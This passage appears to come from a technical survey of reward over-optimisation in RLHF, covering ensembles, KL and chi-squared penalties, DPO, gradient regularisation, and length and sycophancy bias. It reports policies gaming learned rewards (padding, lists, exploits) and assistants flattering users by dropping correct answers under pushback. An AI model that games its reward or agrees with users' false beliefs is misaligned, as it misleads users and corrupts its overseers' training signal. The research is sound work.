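Suppose five reward models give one response scores of 1.9, 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 5.0, and all give another response 2.2. The first response has the higher mean, 2.6 to 2.2, because of a single high score that is probably a mistake. The second response ranks higher by lowest score, 2.2 to 1.9, and by the mean minus half the variance, 2.2 to 1.88.

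With best-of-n sampling of up to 12,500 responses, the two cautious methods showed no over-optimisation, but taking the mean did lead to it when the labels were noisy. All three methods reached higher gold scores than a single reward model of the same size, by up to about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. The advantage looks smaller when individual answers are compared. With noisy labels and 44-million-parameter proxies, the gold model scored the ensembles' choices above a single model's only about 58 per cent of the time.

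With PPO, the cautious methods reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty, weighted at 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final gold score. The comparison does not settle Leo Gao's guess, because the single model was the same size as each of the five in the ensemble, not as large as all five together. But the ensemble is more practical, since it needs only five rounds of fine-tuning and no new pretraining.

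In the printed answers, the variance penalty reduced repetition but did not prevent factual errors. Asked for the airport closest to Seattle, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model kept repeating that the airport was "a major hub". The policy trained with the variance penalty did not repeat itself in this way, but it placed Seattle's main airport about 70 miles east of the city. The airport is actually a short drive south of Seattle.

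Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google came to a less hopeful conclusion in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained their reward models on real human preferences for summaries and chatbot answers, and also tested a reward for factual consistency, learned from other data. They suspected that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network would share too many mistakes. So they pretrained a network called T5 from scratch five times at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

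On test pairs similar to their training data, the 25 reward models of a given size were almost equally accurate. But two models with separate pretraining disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Their disagreement grew as reinforcement learning moved the policy's responses further from the reward models' training data.

Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. In a best-of-n test on Reddit summaries, a larger reward model compared each chosen summary with one from a model that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Summaries chosen by a single reward model won 85.3 per cent of these comparisons on average. The figure was 87.3 per cent for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and 90 per cent for those whose members were pretrained separately.

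With reinforcement learning, however, even the best ensembles had faults that all their members shared, so averaging the scores could not correct them. About 8 per cent of both the preferred and the rejected chatbot answers in the training data contained lists, but after training against the ensemble, roughly 50 per cent of answers did. In summaries, length and copying from the source both doubled. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, leaving fewer claims that could be wrong.

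*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, training on it approaches training on the average score that such models give. That average is the true reward if the models' errors are independent and cancel out, but if the models share a bias, adding more of them does not remove it.

Both teams found that ensembles beat single reward models and work well together with a KL penalty. They disagree about whether ensembles can eliminate over-optimisation. Coste and colleagues concluded that they can practically eliminate it, even with the kind of ensemble that Eisenstein and colleagues found weaker. Differences in the labels may explain much of the disagreement. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, which favours no particular kind of answer. Human preferences can consistently favour length or copying, and Eisenstein and colleagues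 found slight preferences for both in their data. They also trained each policy roughly to convergence, and note that a policy measured partway through training may not yet have fully exploited its reward. Their result is probably the better guide to RLHF with human labels.

### What a synthetic judge leaves out

Gao and colleagues treat the gold score as correct by definition, and one of their examples shows how big an assumption this is. They asked "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and used a 12-million-parameter proxy to pick the best answer.

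| Responses sampled | Chosen answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The drop in gold score from "a sponge" to "a tornado" counts as over-optimisation in this experiment. But the gold model also scored "a pothole" above "a sponge", the standard answer to the riddle, so if the policy had learned to answer "a pothole", that would have counted as an improvement.

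On LessWrong, leogao listed three gaps between a reward and what people want. The reward model may be unreliable on text unlike its training data, it may not fit that data perfectly, and the data may not reflect what people intend. The experiment captures the first two but not the third, which he thought might account for most of the difficulty of specifying the right goal. The copied summaries of 2019 are an example of the third gap, because a gold model trained on those labellers' choices would have scored them highly too.

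Gold and proxy models can also share mistakes because they are similar networks. Eisenstein and colleagues saw this hide over-optimisation. Their main judge was trained on the same preferences as the reward models. When they used PaLM 2, a Google language model not trained on those preferences, as a judge, they found more cases in which further reinforcement learning made answers worse. Lambert describes a check in which Anthropic split real human choices in half, trained a separate 52-billion-parameter model on each half, optimised the policy against one model and measured it with the other. This removes the artificial judge, but Eisenstein and colleagues argue that it may still understate the problem because both models came from the same pretraining data.

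Gao and colleagues also warned that the laws might not hold for models capable enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately, which the models they studied could not do.

### Tests on newer models

The general shape of the curves has held up. Coste and colleagues reproduced it with open models, although for best-of-n they had trouble seeing a decline within their budget unless they added label noise. The most recent large test, *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), looked for a rule that Gao and colleagues had lacked, for how the curves depend on the amount of data. It used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, Qwen3 proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons.

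They began with a simplified model in which the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. For M comparisons, they proved that

gain in true quality ≤ σ × √(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM)),

where p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Suppose p is 0.001. With 300,000 comparisons, the logarithm is 6.4, so the limit stops rising once the policy has moved 6.4 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that figure only to 8.7 nats. Developers who collect more data can therefore allow the policy to move further, but only slightly.

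In this model, if a proxy makes the best possible use of the comparisons, the true reward levels off as the proxy is optimised and never declines, because the proxy's scores are right on average even for the responses it rates highest. If the true reward does fall, the proxy is extrapolating worse than its data would allow.

In the experiments, the highest gold score from best-of-n grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). For the smallest proxy, this formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 57.1 per cent for growth in proportion to M. Plain log M explained 99.0 per cent, too close to √(log M) to show which formula is right for that proxy. With noiseless labels, √(log M) had a clearer advantage for the larger proxies. True quality was not normally distributed on the four prompts the researchers examined, so the formula seems to work outside the conditions of the proof.

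Aouad and colleagues used best-of-n and also reweighted sampled responses according to their proxy scores, without training a policy. The reweighting imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, but not the many steps of PPO. Their results therefore support the square-root growth that Gao and colleagues found, but do not test the law d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning. They used a reward model as the judge and left tests with human preferences to future work.

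## 2022–2026: what a KL penalty guarantees, and other restraints

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty did little more than stopping training early. Their experiments could not show the most such a penalty can achieve, but researchers can partly derive this mathematically, because the policy that maximises the penalised reward has an exact formula. They have used this formula to work out when the penalty fails, to train models without a separate reward model, and to design other restraints.

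### The policy that maximises the penalised reward

For a single prompt, let π(y) be the policy's probability of response y, ρ(y) the reference model's probability and r(y) the learned reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

J(π) = sum over y of π(y) × [r(y) − β log(π(y) ÷ ρ(y))].

The policy that does this is

π*(y) = ρ(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) ÷ Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) includes a short proof:

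1. Take the logarithm of the formula and rearrange it to get r(y) = β log(π*(y) ÷ ρ(y)) + β log Z.
2. Substitute this for r(y) in J. The reference probabilities cancel, which leaves J(π) = β log Z − β × KL(π, π*).
3. The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. So J is highest when π equals π*.

The best policy therefore multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with that answer's reward. For example, suppose a prompt has three possible answers, one of which exploits a mistake in the reward model.

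| Answer | Reference probability | Learned reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.699 | 1 | 1 |
| Weak | 0.300 | 0 | 0 |
| Exploit | 0.001 | 5 | −2 |

The formula gives these policies:

| β | Good | Weak | Exploit | KL (nats) | Average learned reward | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.699 | 0.300 | 0.001 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.205 | 0.008 | 0.03 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
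| 1 | 0.809 | 0.128 | 0.063 | 0.27 | 1.13 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.011 | 0.801 | 5.07 | 4.19 | −1.41 |

With a strong penalty, the policy mostly shifts from weak answers to good ones, and true value rises. As the penalty weakens, the policy increasingly favours the exploit, and true value falls. This is the over-optimisation curve that Gao and colleagues measured. Every policy in the table is already the exact optimum for its β, so better training could not remove the curve.

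Choosing a better β would not help much either. No value of β raises the average true value above about 0.77, although a policy that always gave the good answer would score 1. Testing the reward model on the reference model's own answers would also have given little warning. The exploit is so rare in those answers that the learned reward and the true value have a correlation of 0.89.

Real training only approximates this optimum, as Ziegler and colleagues found. Developers also estimate the KL divergence from samples and often clip extreme values of the log ratio to reduce noise. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) shows that clipping changes the objective, and that collecting more data does not remove the resulting error.

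### The formula as Bayesian updating

In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) pointed out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference model supplies the prior probabilities, exp(r ÷ β) serves as the evidence, and π* is the updated distribution. By step 2 of the proof, training moves the policy towards π*.

On this reading, the penalty has a purpose unrelated to errors in the reward. Without it, the policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, which Korbak and colleagues call distribution collapse. They stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward. The model could then write only one text, which few people would want even if it were the best text possible.

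The Bayesian view also separates the choice of a target distribution from the method of reaching it. For example, if developers want a chatbot never to swear, the target can give zero probability to every reply with a swear word and leave the relative probabilities of all other replies unchanged. They could reach that target by training the model, or by discarding any reply with a swear word and sampling again.

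But an update on misleading evidence can favour the wrong answer. At β = 1, the learned reward in the example counts as 55-to-1 evidence for the exploit over the good answer. At β = 0.5, it counts as 2,981 to 1, or about 55 squared. Halving β is like counting the same evidence twice, and Bayes' rule does not determine how many times developers should count a reward model's score. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account offers limited guidance on such settings, and that policies can exploit errors in reward models.

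### Catastrophic Goodhart

In the example, the policy had to diverge by 5 nats to do serious damage. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask whether a policy could earn a very high false reward while hardly diverging. They treat the learned reward as the sum of true value and an error, and show that this depends on how often extreme errors occur.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability that a value exceeds t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so a single day can outweigh years of ordinary trading.

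The proof builds a policy directly. Choose a high threshold t, and raise the total probability of responses that score above t to c ÷ t, where c is the gain in average reward that the policy is to achieve. Those responses each score more than t, so together they add about c or more to the average. The cost is roughly

KL ≈ (c ÷ t) × log((c ÷ t) ÷ original probability of scoring above t).

The table gives the exact KL divergence for c = 10 with two invented reward distributions. The probability of scoring above t is 1 ÷ t³ in the heavy-tailed distribution and exp(−t) in the light-tailed one.

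| Threshold t | New probability of scoring above t | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1.06 | 9.67 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 9.94 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0003 | 10.00 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can gain 10 points of reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model by giving a vastly overrated response once in every 100,000 responses. The same method works for a gain of a million points. Since the policy behaves like the reference model the rest of the time, its average true value hardly changes. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. With the light tail, the KL divergence stays near 10 nats however high the threshold is.

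The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with an ordinary penalty, reward and KL divergence would more likely both keep growing, and true value might then grow too. They are more worried about systems that adjust β to keep the KL divergence at a fixed target, as Ziegler and colleagues did in their style experiments. Once rare exploits earn a large reward, a policy held at a fixed KL divergence loses little reward if its ordinary answers get worse, but much more if it uses the exploits less often.

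Capping the reward prevents the problem, because a bounded reward has no heavy tail. But a capped reward can misrepresent what people want. For example, if a trading program's reward stops falling once losses are large, the program gets the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

### Light tails and dependent errors

Kwa and colleagues also prove that the best policy's true value grows without limit as β approaches zero, provided that true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it. This result extends the finding of Gao and colleagues that normally distributed noise slows improvement but does not reverse it.

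To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They used each to score 30,000 random token sequences, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores for the written texts looked approximately normal, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous.

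Random samples seldom reach the extreme tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. The best they found scored only about 2.2, and the chat model would almost never have written it. A policy that used it 1 per cent of the time would diverge from the chat model by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. This is good evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a practical danger for that reward model, though a stronger search might have found worse sequences.

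If reward models are light-tailed, heavy tails can't explain why true quality fell in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the likely reason is that errors are not independent of quality. The same is true in the invented example, where rewards never exceed 5, and so have no heavy tail, but the one large error belongs to the worst answer.

Even errors that average zero at every level of quality can make a high score a poor guide to quality. In a case adapted from Kwa and colleagues, quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. Answers within one standard deviation of the average get random errors with standard deviation 2, and all other answers get none. The highest scores then come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so even if a developer selects very strictly for score, nearly all the chosen answers will be within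 one standard deviation of average quality.

The guarantee therefore holds only under a condition that real reward models probably violate. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

### DPO: the policy as its own reward model

The first step of the proof expressed the reward in terms of the best policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this to train a policy on human choices without a reward model or reinforcement learning. Every policy is the best policy for some reward, namely

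r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) ÷ ρ(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over every possible response to the prompt, which makes it very expensive to estimate. But the pairwise loss for reward models uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z(x) cancels. Substituting the formula into that loss gives

loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(preferred) ÷ ρ(preferred)) − β log(π(rejected) ÷ ρ(rejected))).

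Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy to minimise this loss over a fixed set of human choices. Training makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones, and the largest updates come from pairs the policy currently ranks wrongly.

Before training, the policy equals the reference model, so the predicted probability of every choice is 0.5. If β is 0.1, the policy must multiply the ratio of the preferred response's probability to the rejected one's by about 22,000 to raise the prediction for one pair to 0.73. For responses of 100 tokens, it can do this by raising the probability of each preferred token by only about 5 per cent and lowering that of each rejected token by about 5 per cent.

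DPO is much simpler than PPO because it doesn't require generating responses from the policy during training or learning a value function. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO controlled sentiment in text better than PPO, and did as well or better at summarising and answering single requests.

### Over-optimisation without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that a policy trained with DPO over-optimises even though it has no separate reward model whose mistakes it could exploit. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, they trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They also tried IPO and SLiC, which replace DPO's loss with other functions of the same difference. GPT-4 compared the summaries with the human-written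 ones.

As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates rose and then fell. Many of the models with weak penalties performed best after only a quarter of one pass through the data. The formula that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic in d. The curves therefore resemble those from reinforcement learning, but it is less certain that they follow the same formula.

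The smallest models deteriorated soonest. IPO, which aims for a fixed gap between the two responses instead of an ever larger one, was the least affected, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline. Correcting for summary length did not solve the problem. Developers also could not detect it from the training metrics, because a DPO model's accuracy at ranking pairs of responses was almost unrelated to the quality of its own summaries.

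This is because DPO's loss compares only responses in the data. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, all equally likely under the reference model. One labeller preferred the first to the second, another preferred the second to the first, and nobody saw the third. The loss is lowest when the policy makes the first two equally probable. It is equally low whether the policy splits nearly all its probability evenly between those two or gives nearly all of it to the third and splits the rest evenly.

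With real text, almost every possible response is like the third one. In a small artificial task with a single recorded preference, all three methods shifted probability to sequences outside the data, while both recorded sequences became less likely. In RLHF, the reward model may overrate an unfamiliar response, but the policy still has to generate that response and have it scored. In DPO, the policy itself extrapolates to unfamiliar responses, and nothing during training checks the result.

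### Chi-squared penalties

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is simply too weak against responses that the data does not cover. If rewards range from 0 to R, the best policy under a KL penalty can make a response up to about exp(R ÷ β) times as probable as the reference model does. They propose adding a penalty based on another measure, the chi-squared divergence:

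½ × average over the reference model's responses of (π(y) ÷ ρ(y) − 1)².

With this penalty, the limit is only about 1 + R ÷ β. For R = 5 and β = 0.5, that is a factor of 11 instead of 22,000. The limit is lower because the penalty for making a rare response more common grows with the ratio of its new probability to its old one, whereas a KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of that ratio.

In the invented example, replacing the KL penalty with a chi-squared one at β = 0.7 gives the good answer a probability of 0.993 and the exploit 0.007. The average true value is 0.98, well above 0.77, the best possible with a KL penalty. But the improvement depends on the exploit being rare in the reference model, and it disappears if the penalty is too weak, as at β = 0.01, where the average true value is −0.20.

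Huang and colleagues turned the idea into a small change to DPO. Their method, χPO, replaces the logarithm of the probability ratio in DPO with the ratio plus its logarithm. They compared the two methods on Reddit summaries, using a 1-billion-parameter model and GPT-4o as the judge.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
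| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting, in the first row, the difference between χPO and DPO is within the margin of error, but χPO does much less damage when training runs too long or the penalty is too small. Comparing them at equal β favors χPO somewhat, since the same β restrains the policy more under χPO, but DPO did not beat it at any of the settings.

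Huang and colleagues also prove that χPO does nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. But χPO is cautious, so it may pass over an excellent response that is rare in the data. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that human choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the best β depends on quantities that developers do not know. They also prove that no method can give the same guarantee when choices do not follow a single consistent score.

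*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking differently but arrives at a similar penalty. It assumes that the learned reward correlates with the true one under the reference policy, as in the invented example. Hacking occurs when optimising the learned reward makes the true reward lower than it was under the reference policy. Adding a chi-squared penalty on changes in how often the policy reaches each situation and takes each action there provably improves the true reward. In test environments designed to encourage reward hacking, this kind of penalty often did better than KL, and the results depended less on the penalty's weight.

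According to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), the required penalty strength is the standard deviation of the learned reward times √(1 − correlation²), where the correlation is between the learned and true rewards. A correlation of 0.6 requires a strength of 0.8 standard deviations, and a correlation of 0.9 requires 0.44. Developers can therefore relax the penalty as the reward model improves, but they need some measurements of the true reward to know the correlation.

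Ensembles of reward models are another way to be cautious about uncertain scores. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) derives the common rules for combining the models' scores from the same KL-penalised objective.

### Fresh labels and a moving reference

Penalties don't correct the reward model's mistakes, but retraining the reward model on new samples from the policy can. If labellers in the invented example saw the exploit and the reward model learned to score it −2, the policy at β = 0.5 would have an average true value of about 0.95 instead of −1.41, and a weak penalty would be an advantage.

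The samples need to come from a policy that has already begun to exploit the reward. A sample of 100 answers from the reference model has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing the exploit, while 100 answers from the policy at β = 1 will almost certainly contain it. This helps explain why Christiano and colleagues had trouble only when they collected all their comparisons at the start. Huang and colleagues agree that new feedback reduces over-optimisation, but call it costly and often impractical.

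A cheaper proposal is to keep the reward model and change the reference model. In a reference reset, developers replace the reference model with the current policy every so often, so that the KL penalty measures distance from a more recent starting point. In theory this should be no help at all. If training reaches the optimum each time, k rounds with penalty β give

ρ(y) × exp(k × r(y) ÷ β), rescaled to sum to 1,

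which is the best policy for a single round with penalty β ÷ k. In Bayesian terms, each reset counts the same evidence again. Four rounds at β = 2 in the invented example would end at −1.41.

In practice, resets worked much better than that. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A larger reward model provided the preferences and judged the results. The figures are win rates against reference summaries.

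| Model | Fixed reference | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion parameters | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

For the 1-billion-parameter model, no weaker fixed penalty matched the resets, so the benefit must come from the path training takes rather than the optimum of its objective. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and then levelled off. If training continued past that point, the reward model became more accurate on the policy's current responses, but this extra training means that resets need many more steps. Resets did little for DPO.

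### Gradient regularisation

Ackermann and colleagues think resets work by leading the policy to flat regions, where small changes to its weights hardly change the reward. They argue that a slight change to a response should not sharply change its true quality. If the learned reward does change sharply, as it does around a narrow peak, it is probably wrong there.

Their method, gradient regularisation, penalises steepness directly. The policy maximises

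average reward − γ × (length of the gradient)²,

where the gradient measures how fast the average reward changes as the weights change, and γ sets the strength of the penalty. To estimate the effect of the second term, the algorithm computes the gradient twice, once at the current weights and once after a small step along the gradient, and compares the two. It includes no KL penalty, so the policy can move as far from the reference model as it likes, provided that it avoids steep places.

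They tested this with Qwen 2.5 models on AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences for training the reward model and also judged the final answers.

| Restraint | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
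| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

Gradient regularisation did best at every size, and its advantage was larger when the reward model was less accurate. With the most accurate of three reward models, resets did slightly better. Gradient regularisation adds little to the total computation. In one mathematics experiment, it lengthened each policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses took 7.4 seconds.

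Because the same model supplied the preferences and judged the answers, the test cannot reveal faults in that model's preferences. The researchers also acknowledge a gap in the theory. The theory covers smoothly varying actions, while text consists of separate tokens, and it gives no protection against a reward that is wrong over a wide, flat region. A reward model that overrates every long answer might be such a case. Gradient regularisation could then lead the policy towards the error, and a low gradient would falsely reassure developers.

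### Whether the KL penalty is essential

Korbak and colleagues make the strongest claim for the KL penalty. They argue that the divergence must account for the success of RLHF, because reinforcement learning without the penalty makes text degenerate, while some methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well. Kwa and colleagues say the penalty cannot account for that success. The two papers mostly address different dangers. Korbak and colleagues set aside errors in the reward and ask what keeps a model's writing fluent and varied, while Kwa and colleagues ask what protects the model from a mistaken reward. The invented example shows how little a KL penalty may do against such a reward.

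*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that explicit penalties often change little compared with stopping at a chosen KL divergence. But stopping early also keeps the model near the reference model, so this is only an argument against one method of restraint. The AlpacaFarm results are also some evidence that the methods differ. Ackermann and colleagues stopped all those runs early, based on win rates during training, and the KL penalty still raised the largest model's final win rate from 44.2 to 52.8 per cent.

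How much the penalty helps seems to depend on how easily a policy can exploit the reward. Ackermann and colleagues also trained models on the GSM8K school mathematics problems. In some runs, a program checked the answer and its format, and in others, a small language model scored the answer. The table shows true accuracy on new problems.

| Reward and model size | Before training | No restraint | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
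|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| Program, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Language model, 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Language model, 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

With the program as judge, the KL penalty slowed the smaller model's learning and made little difference to the larger one. With the language model as judge, the 1.5-billion-parameter policy ended far worse than it began when unrestrained, and the penalty prevented this. Gradient regularisation did better than the KL penalty in all four settings, so when a policy needs restraint, the restraint need not be a penalty on distance from the reference model. But these experiments used small models and came from one research group, and gradient regularisation has not had the years of use that exposed the KL penalty's weaknesses.

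## 2022–2026: models that learned to please the people who rate them

Developers use KL penalties and similar restraints mainly to limit the damage from a reward model's mistakes. But a reward model can also correctly predict people's choices when those choices are a poor guide to quality, as with the copied summaries of 2019. In such cases, making the reward model more accurate does not help.

### How a slight preference becomes a habit

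Suppose a user states a false belief. The reference model agrees with it 20 per cent of the time and otherwise corrects it. When raters compare the two kinds of answer, they choose the agreeing one 60 per cent of the time. A perfectly accurate reward model then scores agreement higher than correction by log(0.6 ÷ 0.4), or 0.405 points. The best policy under a KL penalty of weight β multiplies the reference model's odds of agreement by exp(0.405 ÷ β).

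| β | Share of answers that agree |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| 1 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 36% |
| 0.1 | 94% |
| 0.05 | 99.9% |

Stiennon and colleagues used a β of 0.05 for their final policies. The penalty does little to prevent a shift toward agreement, because the reference model already agrees fairly often. A policy that always agreed would be only 1.6 nats from the reference model, so its penalty at that β would be 0.08 points.

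Researchers call this habit sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a general formula for the effect of training:

change in share of agreeing answers = p × (1 − p) × (A − C) ÷ Z.

Here p is the share of agreeing answers before training, A and C are the averages of exp(r ÷ β) over agreeing and correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. They infer that training has little to amplify in a model that almost never agrees with false beliefs, but this is true only while the penalty is fairly strong. With the same raters and a β of 0.05, a starting share of 0.1 per cent would grow to 77 per cent at the optimum, though real training might never sample enough agreeing answers to reach that share.

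Raters can prefer agreement in most comparisons without producing this effect. Suppose agreement gets 60 per cent of the votes in nine pairs out of ten, but 1 per cent in the tenth, where the agreeing answer is absurd. The average score difference between agreeing and correcting answers is 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.6, or about −0.1, so light training would slightly favour correction. Strong training could still favour agreement, because its result depends mostly on the highest-scoring answers.

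Shapira and colleagues used public reward models to score replies to factual questions in which the user pushes a wrong answer. A model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Selecting the highest-scoring of n replies (best-of-n) made agreement more common on those questions as n grew, and less common on the rest.

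### Longer answers

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the reward gained in RLHF came just from writing longer replies in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three sets of comparisons. WebGPT contains human choices between long answers to general questions, and Stack uses readers' votes on technical answers. In RLCD, a language model wrote both replies, one of them after a prompt that asked for an unhelpful reply, so no person chose between them.

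The researchers sorted answers into groups of similar length, each spanning 20 tokens, and compared the rewards before and after training within each group.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate of PPO over SFT | 58% | 58% | 63% |
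| Win rate over SFT with length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| How often the longer answer won in the training data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

For the fifth row, Singhal and colleagues dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a set length, such as 156 tokens on WebGPT. Language models acting as judges rated the results about as highly as those of ordinary RLHF. Any preference the judges have for length can't fully explain this, because picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced even longer text on WebGPT and RLCD without significantly improving the judges' ratings. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discourages padding, so the policy has to fill the extra space with description.

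Raters were only partly responsible for the length bias. The longer answer won 55.7 per cent of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the reward model's scores correlated closely with length. As in 2020, the reward model had exaggerated a mild preference. Singhal and colleagues found that reward models made low-confidence predictions for most pairs, and that the pairs they learned to predict confidently were mostly those where the longer answer won. A better reward model might therefore reduce length bias, though it could not remove the part that comes from raters.

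None of the corrections they tried worked on all three datasets. When they penalised length directly or left long answers out of training, the reward often stopped rising. They also balanced the training data so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones. On Stack, this cut answers to 148 tokens, and the judges preferred them to ordinary PPO's answers 57 per cent of the time. On WebGPT, the reward model trained on balanced data ranked only 52.6 per cent of pairs correctly, little better than guessing.

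Length also distorted public rankings. According to Lambert, the chatbot benchmarks AlpacaEval and WildBench added length corrections after researchers reported that a 7-billion-parameter model had beaten GPT-4 on AlpacaEval. He also describes how Meta, when it launched Llama 4 in April 2025, advertised second place on Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote between two models' answers. Meta had earned that rank with an experimental version tuned for Arena voters, which gave long, enthusiastic answers full of emoji. The version Meta released ranked far lower. Lambert still sees some value in style, since headings and lists can make the same facts easier to use.

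### Agreeing with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants gave more positive feedback on an argument when the user said they liked it. When the user replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98 per cent of questions. GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest rice producer in 2020, then apologised and changed its answer to India. A user who hesitantly suggested a wrong answer could lower Llama 2's accuracy by up to 27 per cent.

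To find out whether human choices encouraged this, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or more assertive, and a statistical model used those features to predict which response the human had chosen. The predictions were right 71.3 per cent of the time, about as often as those of a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But no single feature changed a response's probability of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters also favoured truthful responses.

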